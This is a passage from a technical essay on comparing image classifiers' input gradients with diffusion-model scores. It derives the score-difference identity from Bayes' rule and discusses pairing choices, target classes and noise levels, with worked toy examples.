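# Diffusion-model scores as a reference for classifier input gradients

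## What is compared, and why a diffusion model can serve as the reference

An image classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Its input gradient is the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to the pixel values. This vector has one number for each pixel value, which gives how fast the output rises as that value rises. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and people mostly use it to generate new ones. It also yields an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log probability density of images. The score has the same shape as the input gradient and points towards more probable images. Since 2022 some researchers have used scores as a standard for input gradients, either to measure how sensible a classifier's gradients are or to train the classifier so that its gradients match the scores.

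### Gradients that look meaningful

A classifier computes a logit for each class, which is a raw number with no fixed scale. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The input gradient is the derivative of either a class's logit or the logarithm of its probability with respect to the pixel values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the gradient has 3,072 entries, and an entry of 0.2 means that raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit or log-probability by about 0.002.

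How these vectors look depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) describes how changing a photograph step by step to raise a standard network's output for a target class generally produces a grainy version of the original. If the network was adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to make it misclassify them, the result resembles the target class. Santurkar and colleagues had already shown this for adversarial training, and Kaur and colleagues also found it under randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the image. So the property may well belong to robust classifiers in general, whose output changes little under small changes to the input. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Counterfactual Explanations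 on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) bases its measure of distance between images on adversarially trained networks because their gradients have this property.

Whether a gradient "looks meaningful" is a matter of judgement, not measurement. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, called perceptual alignment a qualitative trait with no existing metric, and tested for it by inspecting altered images. They added that countless gradient directions would be equally aligned, since there are many ways to make an image look more like a given class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attributed the lack of any explanation for perceptual alignment to the same vagueness.

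Accuracy can't be used to check a classifier's input gradients. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged (logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 2 and 0). Adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change the logit gradients without changing the probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) with showing that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy.

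This trick doesn't affect gradients of log probabilities, but they can be badly wrong even when the probabilities are nearly right. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, built an example with 50 input dimensions in which they knew the true class probabilities. Over part of the space, they multiplied the correct probability by a ripple, 1 + sin(nx₁)/n, where x₁ is the first input coordinate. As they raised the frequency n from 10 to 1,000, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) fell from about 0.002 to about 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed near 0.343. With a taller ripple, of height 1/√n, the divergence still fell, from about 0.02 to about 0.002, while the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

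They also proved that a small divergence guarantees a small gradient error if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, but they concede that typical deep networks may not meet all of the smoothness conditions. A classifier can therefore predict well and still have bad gradients, so we need a separate standard for judging gradients.

The Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class for each image, would be the obvious standard, but nobody has it because building it requires knowing the exact distribution of images within every class. Srinivas and colleagues also describe a subtler problem. They assume that images lie on a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. For example, photographs of one cup at every position on a table differ in thousands of pixel values but form a two-dimensional surface. There are no images off the manifold,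 so the Bayes-optimal classifier has no defined output there, and an input gradient depends on how the output changes as one steps off the manifold.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) checks whether a gradient lies along the manifold. It measures the cosine similarity between the gradient of a classifier's loss and that gradient's projection onto the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at a point. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; for (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 0.71. The paper reports consistently low values for classifiers with standard training. But a gradient can lie entirely within the tangent space and still point towards the wrong class, so it is more useful to compare the gradient with a specific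 direction, which a diffusion model supplies.

### From a denoiser to a score

The noised distribution, p(x; σ), is the distribution obtained by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value in a set of images. For a single image, p(x; σ) is a bell curve centred on that image, and for a larger set it is the average of such curves. Because a bell curve is positive everywhere, every point of pixel space has a non-zero density after noising, as *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (2025) notes, even though the manifold itself has zero volume. The gradient is therefore no longer undefined, but the reference now concerns noised images.

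The score at noise level σ is ∇ log p(x; σ), the gradient of the log density with respect to the image x. For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, it is −x. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* that the score is easier to handle than the density. The constant that makes a density integrate to 1 is generally intractable, but it drops out of the gradient of the logarithm.

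A denoiser D(x, σ) takes a noisy image x and outputs an estimate of the clean one. Its link to the score is

∇ log p(x; σ) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

Karras and colleagues derive this for a finite training set of images y₁, y₂ and so on. Suppose the denoiser minimises the expected squared error between its output and the clean image. A given noisy x could have come from any of the training images, and the likelihood that it came from yᵢ is proportional to wᵢ, the height at x of the bell curve around yᵢ. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the candidates, weighted by these likelihoods:

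D(x, σ) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Now take the density, which up to a constant is Σ wᵢ. The slope of each bell curve at x is its height times (yᵢ − x)/σ². The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function, so

∇ log p(x; σ) = [Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − x)/σ²] / Σ wᵢ = (Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ − x) / σ²

and the fraction inside the last bracket is the denoiser again. The step from the noisy image to the best estimate of the clean one is thus the direction in which the density of noised images rises fastest.

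The formula matters because the true score is unknown, so nobody can train a network on it directly. *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* (2024) describes a solution called denoising score matching, which it credits to Vincent. Whoever adds the noise knows both the clean image and the exact noise, so they can compute a target for every training example. *Manifold Induced Biases* traces the much older formula to Miyasawa in 1961, and many papers call it Tweedie's formula.

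The formula needs adjusting for some published models. Many shrink the image by a factor λ while adding the noise, and the score is then (λD − x)/σ², as in Sahu and colleagues' version. Others estimate the noise, rescaled to unit variance, instead of the clean image, and the score is then the negative of that estimate divided by σ.

Suppose there are only two images, each a single pixel, and they are equally common. "Night" has the value −1 and "day" has the value +1. Let σ be 0.5, and let the noisy pixel have the value 0.5. At that value, the Gaussian around day has a height proportional to exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and the Gaussian around night has a height proportional to exp(−4.5) = 0.011, which gives weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The ideal denoiser outputs the weighted average of the two images, 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. The score is (0.964 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.86, which is positive, so brightening the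 pixel slightly makes it more probable.

With σ = 1, the denoiser outputs 0.462 for the same pixel value, so the score is (0.462 − 0.5)/1 ≈ −0.04. This much noise merges the two bells into a single hump centred on 0, so brightening the pixel now slightly lowers the probability density.

### From two scores to a classifier's gradient

The score of all images, whatever their class, is the unconditional score. A diffusion model that also receives a class label y yields the class-conditional score, ∇ log p(x | y), which points towards more probable images of that class. (From here on p stands for noised distributions, all at the same σ.) Bayes' rule connects both to the classifier:

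p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Take logarithms, so that the product and the quotient become a sum and a difference, and then take the gradient with respect to x. The term log p(y) is the log frequency of the class, which does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. What remains is

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

The input gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, and a diffusion model can estimate both scores. The comparison is based on this identity because it lets us estimate the classifier's gradient without having the classifier itself.

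In the one-pixel world with σ = 0.5, the class "day" is a single Gaussian centered at 1, so its score at 0.5 is (1 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2. Subtracting the unconditional score of 1.86 leaves 0.14. We get the same value directly from the Bayes-optimal probability of day, which is 0.982. The slope of its logarithm is (1 − 0.982) × 2/σ² ≈ 0.14.

Srinivas and colleagues write the unconditional score as an average of the class-conditional scores, weighted by each class's probability given the image. When one class is nearly certain, this average is close to that class's own score, which is why the difference is so small. The difference is larger in magnitude for the improbable class, night, where it is −6 − 1.86 = −7.86 at the same point.

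When we substitute the denoiser formula for both scores, the noisy image x cancels, and the score difference becomes the output of the class-conditional denoiser minus the output of the unconditional one, divided by σ². We can therefore visualize the difference by denoising the same noisy image with and without the label "horse" and comparing the results. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) also connects a classifier's sensitivity to changes in the image with the effect of a label on the denoised image.

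Researchers used the identity to generate images before anyone used it to judge classifiers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the class-conditional score as the sum of the unconditional score and the classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol proposed in 2021, is based on this sum. It adds a trained classifier's gradient to the unconditional score so that the diffusion model produces images of the desired class. Ho and Salimans then replaced the separate classifier's gradient with the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, a step that *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) derives from the same identity. To judge a classifier, one computes its gradient and this score difference separately and checks how closely they agree.

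The identity holds at one noise level at a time, and the classifier in it is a classifier of noised images. Guidance uses such a classifier. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) gives the classifier both the noised image and the diffusion time as inputs, and trains it on noised images with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability assigned to the correct class. An ordinary classifier is trained on clean images. To account for this difference, Ganz and colleagues assumed that log p(y | x) is about the same for a clean image and its noised version at suitable noise levels. This is reasonable for a little noise but cannot hold for a lot. Even the one-pixel classifier gives a pixel value of 0.5 a 98% probability of day at σ = 0.5 and only 73% at σ = 1.

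### Two founding papers and four choices

Two papers put the identity into practice. Ganz and colleagues (2022 preprint) used score differences as training targets. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the classifier's input gradient and the score difference, and obtained more robust classifiers. Srinivas and colleagues used scores to evaluate classifiers that were already trained, and to their knowledge were the first to compare robust gradients quantitatively with an independent estimate of the score. They used LPIPS, which uses a network's internal activations to compute how different two images look, and found that the gradients of moderately robust classifiers were closest to the score. They took the score itself as a proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient, arguing that both lie on the same data manifold. This justification is looser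 than Bayes' rule, under which the gradient is a difference of two scores.

Repeating such a comparison requires four choices. The most basic is which derivative of the classifier to compare with which diffusion vector. In the one-pixel world at σ = 1, the unconditional score is −0.04 and the score difference for day is +0.54, so these two candidates for the reference direction have opposite signs.

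The reference also depends on the noise level, and the smallest possible level is not a safe default. According to *TCFG* (2025), for an image close to the data manifold, the score points straight at the manifold as the noise approaches zero. The score is then perpendicular to the directions along which real images vary, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that scores lie along the manifold.

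The next step is to check the score, because the network's estimate contains errors and subtracting one score from another magnifies them. At σ = 0.5 in the one-pixel world, an unconditional score 8% too high would be enough to make the score difference for day negative. The remaining choice is the similarity measure. Cosine similarity compares two vectors entry by entry and ignores their lengths, whereas LPIPS compares them as pictures, so a pair can be similar by one measure but not by the other.

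## Choosing which classifier gradient to compare with which score

For a single image, a classifier with ten classes has ten logit gradients and ten log-probability gradients, and one can add them up in various ways. A diffusion model offers ten class-conditional scores, an unconditional score and the differences between them. Three pairings of these vectors have some theory behind them:

| Classifier gradient | Diffusion vector | What a match would show |
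|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one class's log probability | Score difference for that class | The class probabilities change with the image as the true ones do |
| Gradient of one class's logit | Class-conditional score | The logit behaves like the log density of that class's images |
| Sum of all logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities | Unconditional score | The logits together behave like the log density of all images |

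By Bayes' rule, if a classifier's probabilities are correct, the input gradient of its log-probability for a class equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. That gradient does not have to match either score alone. Comparing the logit gradients with either score also tests whether the logits encode how probable the image is. This holds at any fixed noise level σ, although the directions change with σ.

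### What the class probabilities determine

The softmax makes the log probability of class i equal to zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

which is the class's own logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. If one adds the same function g(x) to every logit, both terms gain ∇g, because the weights sum to 1, so it cancels here but stays in the logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

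In the one-pixel world, with "night" at −1, "day" at +1 and σ = 0.5, a logit's gradient can change sign while the classifier's probabilities stay the same. The logits 4x for day and −4x for night give exactly the Bayes-optimal probabilities. Adding −10x to both leaves those probabilities unchanged but moves the slope of the day logit from 4 to −6. At a pixel value of 0.5, the class-conditional score for day is 2, so the day logit's gradient has the same sign as the score before the change and the opposite sign afterwards. The slope of the log probability of day there is 0.14 in both cases.

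*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same thing on VGG19, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The paper alters the network to change its logits but not its probabilities, then computes heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark the regions that matter for a class. After the change, the logit-based heatmaps highlight the upper left corner of the photograph, while the probability-based heatmaps stay the same. Grad-CAM uses internal activations rather than pixels, but the same argument about the softmax applies.

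Two other derivatives are safe to use because they also depend only on the probabilities. The gradient of the probability is pᵢ∇ log pᵢ, which has the same direction as the log-probability gradient and therefore the same cosine similarity with any reference. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the negative of the log-probability gradient, so it needs a sign flip before the comparison.

The probability-weighted sum of a classifier's log-probability gradients is always zero, so it isn't useful to compare it with the unconditional score. Since pᵢ∇ log pᵢ = ∇pᵢ, the sum is the gradient of Σpᵢ, and Σpᵢ is 1 everywhere. In the one-pixel world at 0.5, the score differences are 0.14 and −7.86. Multiplied by the probabilities 0.982 and 0.018, they give +0.14 and −0.14, which cancel.

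Class probabilities contain no information about how common an image is. Suppose photographs with a blue tint become twice as common in every class. This changes the density of images, the unconditional score and every class-conditional score, but it doesn't change the probability that a given photograph shows a cat, or the difference between the class-conditional and unconditional scores. So we can't recover the unconditional score from a classifier's probabilities, however accurate they are.

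Ganz and colleagues used a mixed pairing in their training penalty, comparing the classifier's logit gradient with the diffusion model's score difference. This is fairly harmless in training because the network can learn a g(x) that makes its logits equal its log probabilities, and then the two kinds of gradient coincide. Without the penalty, nothing in training favors that g(x), so I would not use the mixed pairing to evaluate a classifier trained that way.

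### The density implicit in the logits

The case for comparing logit gradients with scores rests on treating the logits as unnormalized log densities. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed treating exp(z_y)/Z as the joint density of the image x and the label y, where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. An energy-based model is any model that defines a density by exponentiating a network's output and dividing by a constant, which usually can't be computed.

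Summing over the labels gives a density for the image alone, p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)/Z. Dividing the joint density by this sum removes Z and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the reading is consistent with the classifier's probabilities. The scores follow by taking logarithms and then gradients:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇z_y

∇ log p(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

Z drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the image. Srinivas and Fleuret assume equally frequent classes when they derive the formula for p(x | y), but the gradient is the same without this assumption because class frequencies don't depend on the image either. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the log-probability gradient again, so the three pairings are consistent if the implicit density is the right one.

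Ordinary training does not push the implicit density toward the true one. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the implicit density by exp(g(x)) without changing the cross-entropy loss. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as an extra degree of freedom in the logits and make use of it. In the one-pixel world, the logits 4x and −4x classify perfectly, but the density they imply is proportional to exp(4x) + exp(−4x), which grows without limit as the pixel becomes brighter or darker, while the true density falls off in both directions.

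Two sets of experiments support the energy-based reading. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier on the density as well as the labels by adding a term to the cross-entropy loss that raises log p(x) for real images and lowers it for images sampled from the model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, the network reached 92.9% accuracy, against 95.8% for a comparable network with standard training. It also generated images, which were scored by Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones in a network's features. Its distance was 38.4, against 25.3 for an early score-based generative model (lower is better). The same logits can therefore provide both a good classifier and a usable density, but the researchers trained this density explicitly.

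Srinivas and Fleuret asked whether the implicit density explains why input gradients have visible structure at all, given that they could be arbitrary. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and added a penalty that pulls the logit gradient towards the true class-conditional score. The true score is unknown, but Hyvärinen had shown in 2005 that one can minimise the expected squared distance to it by minimising the average of

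½‖∇ log p‖² + trace(∇² log p)

in which only the model's own derivatives appear. The trace is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values and is expensive to compute, so they estimated it from the change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. They report that the gradients became more structured and more explanatory when the implicit density moved closer to the data, and less so when it moved away. They went on to conjecture that standard training also produces some of this alignment by accident.

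Applying the reading to ordinary classifiers requires that conjecture, which the experiments don't establish. They show that changing the implicit density changes the gradients, but not what density an existing classifier contains. Comparing the classifier's logit gradients with a diffusion model's scores can help answer that empirical question. High similarity would be evidence that the classifier has picked up something about the density of images, though low similarity would not be evidence that its probabilities are wrong.

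Logit gradients also don't reflect constants added to the logits, though these constants affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to the day logit alone changes no logit gradient, but it multiplies the odds of day by exp(5), about 148. A classifier could therefore match every class-conditional score and still get most of its predictions wrong. Grathwohl and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained their model only on the class-conditional densities, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%. They attribute the poor accuracy of an earlier model of this type to the unknown constant in each class's density, which differs between classes.

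### The pairings that Srinivas and colleagues chose

Srinivas and colleagues followed the energy-based reading and used logit gradients throughout. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, they compared the logit gradient of the predicted class with the score from a class-conditional diffusion model. They did the same for classifiers of full-sized ImageNet photographs, but shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels to estimate the score. On CIFAR-10, they summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score from an unconditional model. They saw no qualitative difference when they used the predicted class and a conditional model instead.

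The CIFAR-10 comparison used an unweighted sum of the logit gradients, but under the energy-based reading each gradient should be weighted by its class probability. Suppose the logits in the one-pixel world are exactly the log densities of the two classes. At a pixel value of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, their gradients are 2 for day and −6 for night. The weighted sum is 0.982 × 2 − 0.018 × 6 = 1.86, which is the correct unconditional score. The unweighted sum is −4, which has the opposite sign. On CIFAR-10, an unweighted sum gives nine tenths of the weight to the nine wrong classes, even when the classifier is certain of the right one.

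Another problem with the plain sum of the logit gradients is that training shapes it only through the features. In most classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the features from the previous layer, with one weight vector per class. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are pⱼ − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for each of the others, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, so they add up to zero. Plain gradient descent on this loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, which keeps its random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this sum without changing its direction. The plain sum of the logit gradients is therefore the gradient of a random combination of features.

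If this applies to the CIFAR-10 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, it is odd that using the plain sum gave the same overall result as using the predicted class. This may be because LPIPS, their similarity measure, responds mainly to features shared by all of a robust network's gradients, such as the object's outline. If so, the agreement is little evidence for either pairing.

### Do vectors on the same manifold point the same way?

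Srinivas and colleagues justified their proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient on the grounds that the two vectors share a manifold, and they listed it among the paper's limitations because they had no better one. But the proof of their own theorem contains a better one. In the proof, the Bayes-optimal log-probability gradient equals the score difference, which is the class-conditional score minus the probability-weighted average of all the class-conditional scores. Their experiments used only one of these two terms at a time.

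Even if both vectors lie along the manifold, we learn very little about the angle between them. Srinivas and colleagues estimated 128-dimensional tangent spaces for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.018 (one over the square root of the number of dimensions). Confining both to the same 128-dimensional space raises this to about ±0.088, with positive and negative values still equally likely.

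The claim that both lie on the same manifold is also doubtful. The same paper divides an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In photographs of cats and dogs against arbitrary backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The paper proves that the Bayes-optimal gradient has no distractor component, because that component is the same for every class and cancels in the subtraction. The class-conditional score keeps this component, since a denoiser given the label "cat" removes noise from the background as well as from the cat. By the paper's own theory, the class-conditional score and the Bayes-optimal gradient therefore lie on different manifolds whenever the images contain distractors.

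The proof also assumes by definition that the scores are tangent to the data manifold, which conflicts with the result in *TCFG* that the score close to the manifold is almost entirely perpendicular to it. *TCFG* also provides indirect evidence that subtraction helps here as well. It collected 17,000 scores per timestep from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, with and without a text condition, and extracted the main directions of each set. The strongest directions, which it identifies with the perpendicular components, agreed better between the two sets than the weaker ones, which it identifies with the tangential components. If that identification is correct, subtracting one score from the other removes a larger share of the perpendicular part, so the score difference is closer to tangent than either score is. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the directions of a whole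 collection of scores, not the two scores of a single image.

A small example that we can compute exactly shows how much the two references can differ. The images have two pixels and come from two equally common Gaussian classes, A centred at (1, 0.1) and B at (−1, −0.1). Within each class, the variance is 1 in the first pixel and 0.01 in the second, so the images from both classes lie close to a single line, which represents the manifold. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 raises each variance by 0.25, to 1.25 and 0.26.

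The score of a Gaussian is the vector from the image to the mean, with each entry divided by its variance. For an image (x₁, x₂), this gives

score of A = ((1 − x₁)/1.25, (0.1 − x₂)/0.26)

score of B = ((−1 − x₁)/1.25, (−0.1 − x₂)/0.26)

Subtracting B's score from A's removes x₁ and x₂ and leaves (1.6, 0.769). The score difference for class A is this vector multiplied by the probability of B, so it points along (0.8, 0.385) for every image, and only its length varies. A perfect classifier's log-probability gradient for class A therefore has a cosine similarity of 1 with the score difference everywhere.

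The score of A, in contrast, always points back towards the centre of A, with each component divided by the variance along that axis. At (2, 0.1), one unit to the right of the centre, the score is (−0.8, 0) and its cosine similarity with the score difference is −0.90. At (0, 0.1), one unit to the left, the score is (0.8, 0) and the cosine similarity is +0.90. Every image in the cloud has a counterpart on the opposite side of the centre where the score is exactly reversed, so the average over the class is zero.

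At (2, 0.1), moving further to the right makes the image less like B, and so more certainly an A, but it also makes it a less typical A. The score difference and the score of A therefore point in nearly opposite directions, even though both lie close to the line on which the clouds lie (the score of A exactly along it, the score difference within about 26 degrees).

The log-probability gradient of a perfect classifier therefore has an average cosine similarity of zero with the class-conditional score, whereas that of a bad classifier can reach the maximum of 1. Let m² be the squared distance of an image from the centre of A, with each squared coordinate divided by its variance, and suppose a classifier gives A the probability exp(−m²/2). The gradient of its log probability is exactly the score of A, so the cosine similarity is 1 for every image. But the classifier assigns half of all noised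 images of A to B, because it gives A a probability below 50% for those images. The perfect classifier correctly classifies 82% of noised images of A.

With logit gradients, the outcome depends on g(x). A perfect classifier with the logits ±(0.8x₁ + 0.385x₂) has a constant logit gradient for A, and its cosine similarity with the score of A averages zero. Adding −0.4x₁² − 1.92x₂² to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, but the logits become the log densities of the two classes, apart from a constant, and the cosine similarity is 1 everywhere. This is consistent with the similarity that Srinivas and colleagues measured between the logit gradients of robust classifiers and diffusion scores, but it means that the similarity is a finding about the implicit density and can't measure how close a classifier is to Bayes-optimal.

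### How to compute the score difference

The most convenient source of the score difference is a single network that can estimate both the class-conditional and unconditional scores. Ganz and colleagues trained a class-conditional diffusion model with C + 1 labels for C classes, the extra label meaning "no class". During training they used the extra label with probability 1/C, on images drawn evenly from all the classes, so that the network learned the unconditional score under that label. To get the score difference, one runs the network on the same noisy image with the class label and again with the extra label, then subtracts. Ganz and colleagues say they used one network to avoid having to rescale the outputs of two models to make them comparable.

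Many published diffusion models already have such a label, because classifier-free guidance, Ho and Salimans's method for steering image generation, needs the same two scores. *No Training, No Problem* (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual practice is to drop the label for 10% to 20% of the training examples. The guidance formula multiplies the score difference by a weight, often larger than 1, and adds the result to the unconditional score. To compare with a classifier, we need only the difference, not the guided score.

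One can also subtract the outputs of two separately trained networks. Srinivas and colleagues had both a conditional and an unconditional model for CIFAR-10, so they could have done this. But two networks make different errors, which are less likely to cancel.

A model that has only real class labels will also do, because the unconditional score is the probability-weighted average of the class-conditional ones. Sadat and colleagues prove this from the density of all images, p(x) = Σ p(y)p(x | y). Its gradient is Σ p(y)p(x | y)∇ log p(x | y), and dividing by p(x) turns the factor in front of each score into p(y | x). The score difference for class y is then

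Σⱼ p(j | x) × (score of class y − score of class j)

This takes one run of the network per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. It also requires the class probabilities of the noisy image, which are better taken from a separate classifier trained on noised images. If they came from the classifier under test, the reference would contain some of that classifier's errors.

Sadat and colleagues proposed a way to generate images that needs much less computation, by replacing the unconditional score with the score for a randomly chosen label. They found the resulting images almost identical to those from standard guidance. However, the approximation is too rough for judging gradients. They prove that its average error is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution used to draw the labels and the true class probabilities, and this gradient is generally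 not zero.

Suppose a noisy image has probabilities of 90% for cat, 9% for dog and 1% for truck. The correct score difference for cat weights the contrast between cat and dog nine times as heavily as the contrast between cat and truck. Drawing labels evenly from the three classes weights both contrasts equally, so the result points too strongly away from trucks. Sadat and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian classes in which the average direction is correct, but two classes have only one contrast, so the weights can affect only the length.

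### Which class to use as the target

The obvious target is the true class of the image, and it is usually the worst one. In the sum above, the term for the true class itself is zero. The remaining weights add up to 1 − p(y | x), so the score difference equals

(1 − p(y | x)) × (score of class y − average score of the other classes)

where the average weights the other classes by their probabilities. When the true class has a probability of 99.9%, the score difference is a thousandth of the contrast in the second bracket. The example of Sadat and colleagues contains the same factor, since their score difference for one class is proportional to the probability of the other.

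Cosine similarity ignores length, so in exact arithmetic this would not matter. In practice, the reference is a tiny difference between two large estimates, so small errors in either can determine its direction. Rounding can also change the direction of the classifier's own gradient. The standard formula multiplies the true class's logit gradient by 1 − p, where p is that class's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes have a combined probability below about 0.00000003. The true class's term then disappears while the other classes' terms remain, so the computed gradient has the wrong direction. This can happen when a confident classifier is given easy images.

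The problem on the classifier's side is easy to fix by using the gradient of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the log-probability gradient. The log-odds gradient equals the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − p, so it has the same direction but doesn't shrink as p approaches 1. It can be computed stably from the logits as the gradient of z_y − log Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the other classes only. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves this gradient unchanged.

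Choosing a target class other than the true one fixes a reference computed by subtracting an unconditional estimate, which no such formula can do. For a class k to which the image does not belong, the score difference is roughly the score of class k minus the score of the true class, without being scaled down. Ganz and colleagues computed a reference for every class, so nine of the ten vectors for each CIFAR-10 image are for classes other than its own.

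At low noise, the score for a wrong class is an extrapolation, because the network was trained on almost no similar images with that label. For example, it was trained on almost nothing like a noisy horse labeled "truck". This should be less of a problem for classes that people could plausibly confuse with the true one, such as deer for a horse.

Another option is to compare two classes directly. The gradient of z_y − z_k is the gradient of log(p(y | x)/p(k | x)), and for a Bayes-optimal classifier it equals the score of class y minus the score of class k. Like the log-probability gradient, it depends only on the classifier's probabilities, because g(x) cancels in the difference of the logits. It doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident, and it needs no unconditional score, so any class-conditional diffusion model can provide the reference. In the two-pixel example it gives (1.6, 0.769)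 for every image. It doesn't show how the remaining classes affect the classifier's output, so a study of a ten-class problem would have to repeat the comparison for several pairs.

The target should be the same for all the classifiers in a comparison. Srinivas and colleagues used the class that each classifier predicted. When two classifiers predict different classes for an image, their gradients are then compared with different references, and this happens most often with inaccurate classifiers. Fixing the targets in advance, from the true labels or from a list of class pairs, avoids this problem.

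The targets in an average are also not independent of each other. The probability-weighted sum of the score differences is zero, so the references for ten classes contain at most nine independent directions. With two classes, the references point in exactly opposite directions, as do the classifier's two log-probability gradients, so both targets give the same cosine similarity and the second adds no information.

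## Choosing the noise level and the point of evaluation

The score depends on the noise level σ, so changing σ changes the reference direction even for the same classifier and image. The comparison also needs a point at which to compute the score and the classifier gradient. Most classifiers are trained on clean images and denoisers on noisy ones, so any single point is a poor input for one of the two networks. In the two founding papers, σ was chosen by visual inspection, and neither paper states the point at which the scores were computed.

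### Too much noise and too little

Ganz and colleagues describe the choice of the timestep t as a trade-off. With a large t, the score difference is largely unrelated to the image, and with a small t it means nothing to a human viewer. They plotted score differences for a range of timesteps, saw features of the target class only in the middle of the range, and chose a middle value, which the paper doesn't report. They point out that, because they needed only one t, one could train the diffusion model at that noise level alone, which would make training much shorter.

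Both ends of the noise range make sense if we think of the score difference as the change the label makes to the denoised image. At very high noise, the noisy image contains almost no information about the clean one, so the best possible output is the average horse image if the label is "horse" and the average of all images if there is no label. The difference between these two averages is the same for every image in the dataset.

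At very low noise, an exact denoiser given the label "horse" would return the horse image closest to the input, because the bell curves around all other horse images are negligibly low there. For a photograph of a deer, the exact score difference for "horse" would point from the deer to the nearest horse image in pixel space. Ganz and colleagues used the step to the nearest target-class image in a limited set as one of their simpler training targets.

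Trained networks seem to behave differently. Ganz and colleagues report that the conditional and unconditional scores are almost identical at low noise. For the true class, this would hold even with exact scores, since their difference contains the factor 1 − p(y | x), which is then close to zero. For other classes, the scores are probably so similar because a network can denoise a nearly clean image of a deer without using the label.

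Srinivas and colleagues used σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 on ImageNet-64. They picked the levels at which the estimated score looked best before they ran the LPIPS experiments. This order rules out the worst abuse, trying several levels and keeping the one that favours robust classifiers.

A milder problem remains, because they chose the reference for how it looks and then judged gradients with LPIPS, which measures visual similarity. A gradient with clean outlines will tend to be closer to a reference with clean outlines, even if neither has much to do with class probabilities. This choice can't explain all their results, because excessively robust classifiers scored worse than moderately robust ones against the same reference. But the amount of robustness that scores best could depend on σ, and using one noise level per dataset can't show whether it does.

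### The cost of a large σ when the scores are exact

We know the exact scores of the previous section's two Gaussian classes, so any mismatch between the reference and the best classifier of clean images must come from the noise level, not from errors in a network.

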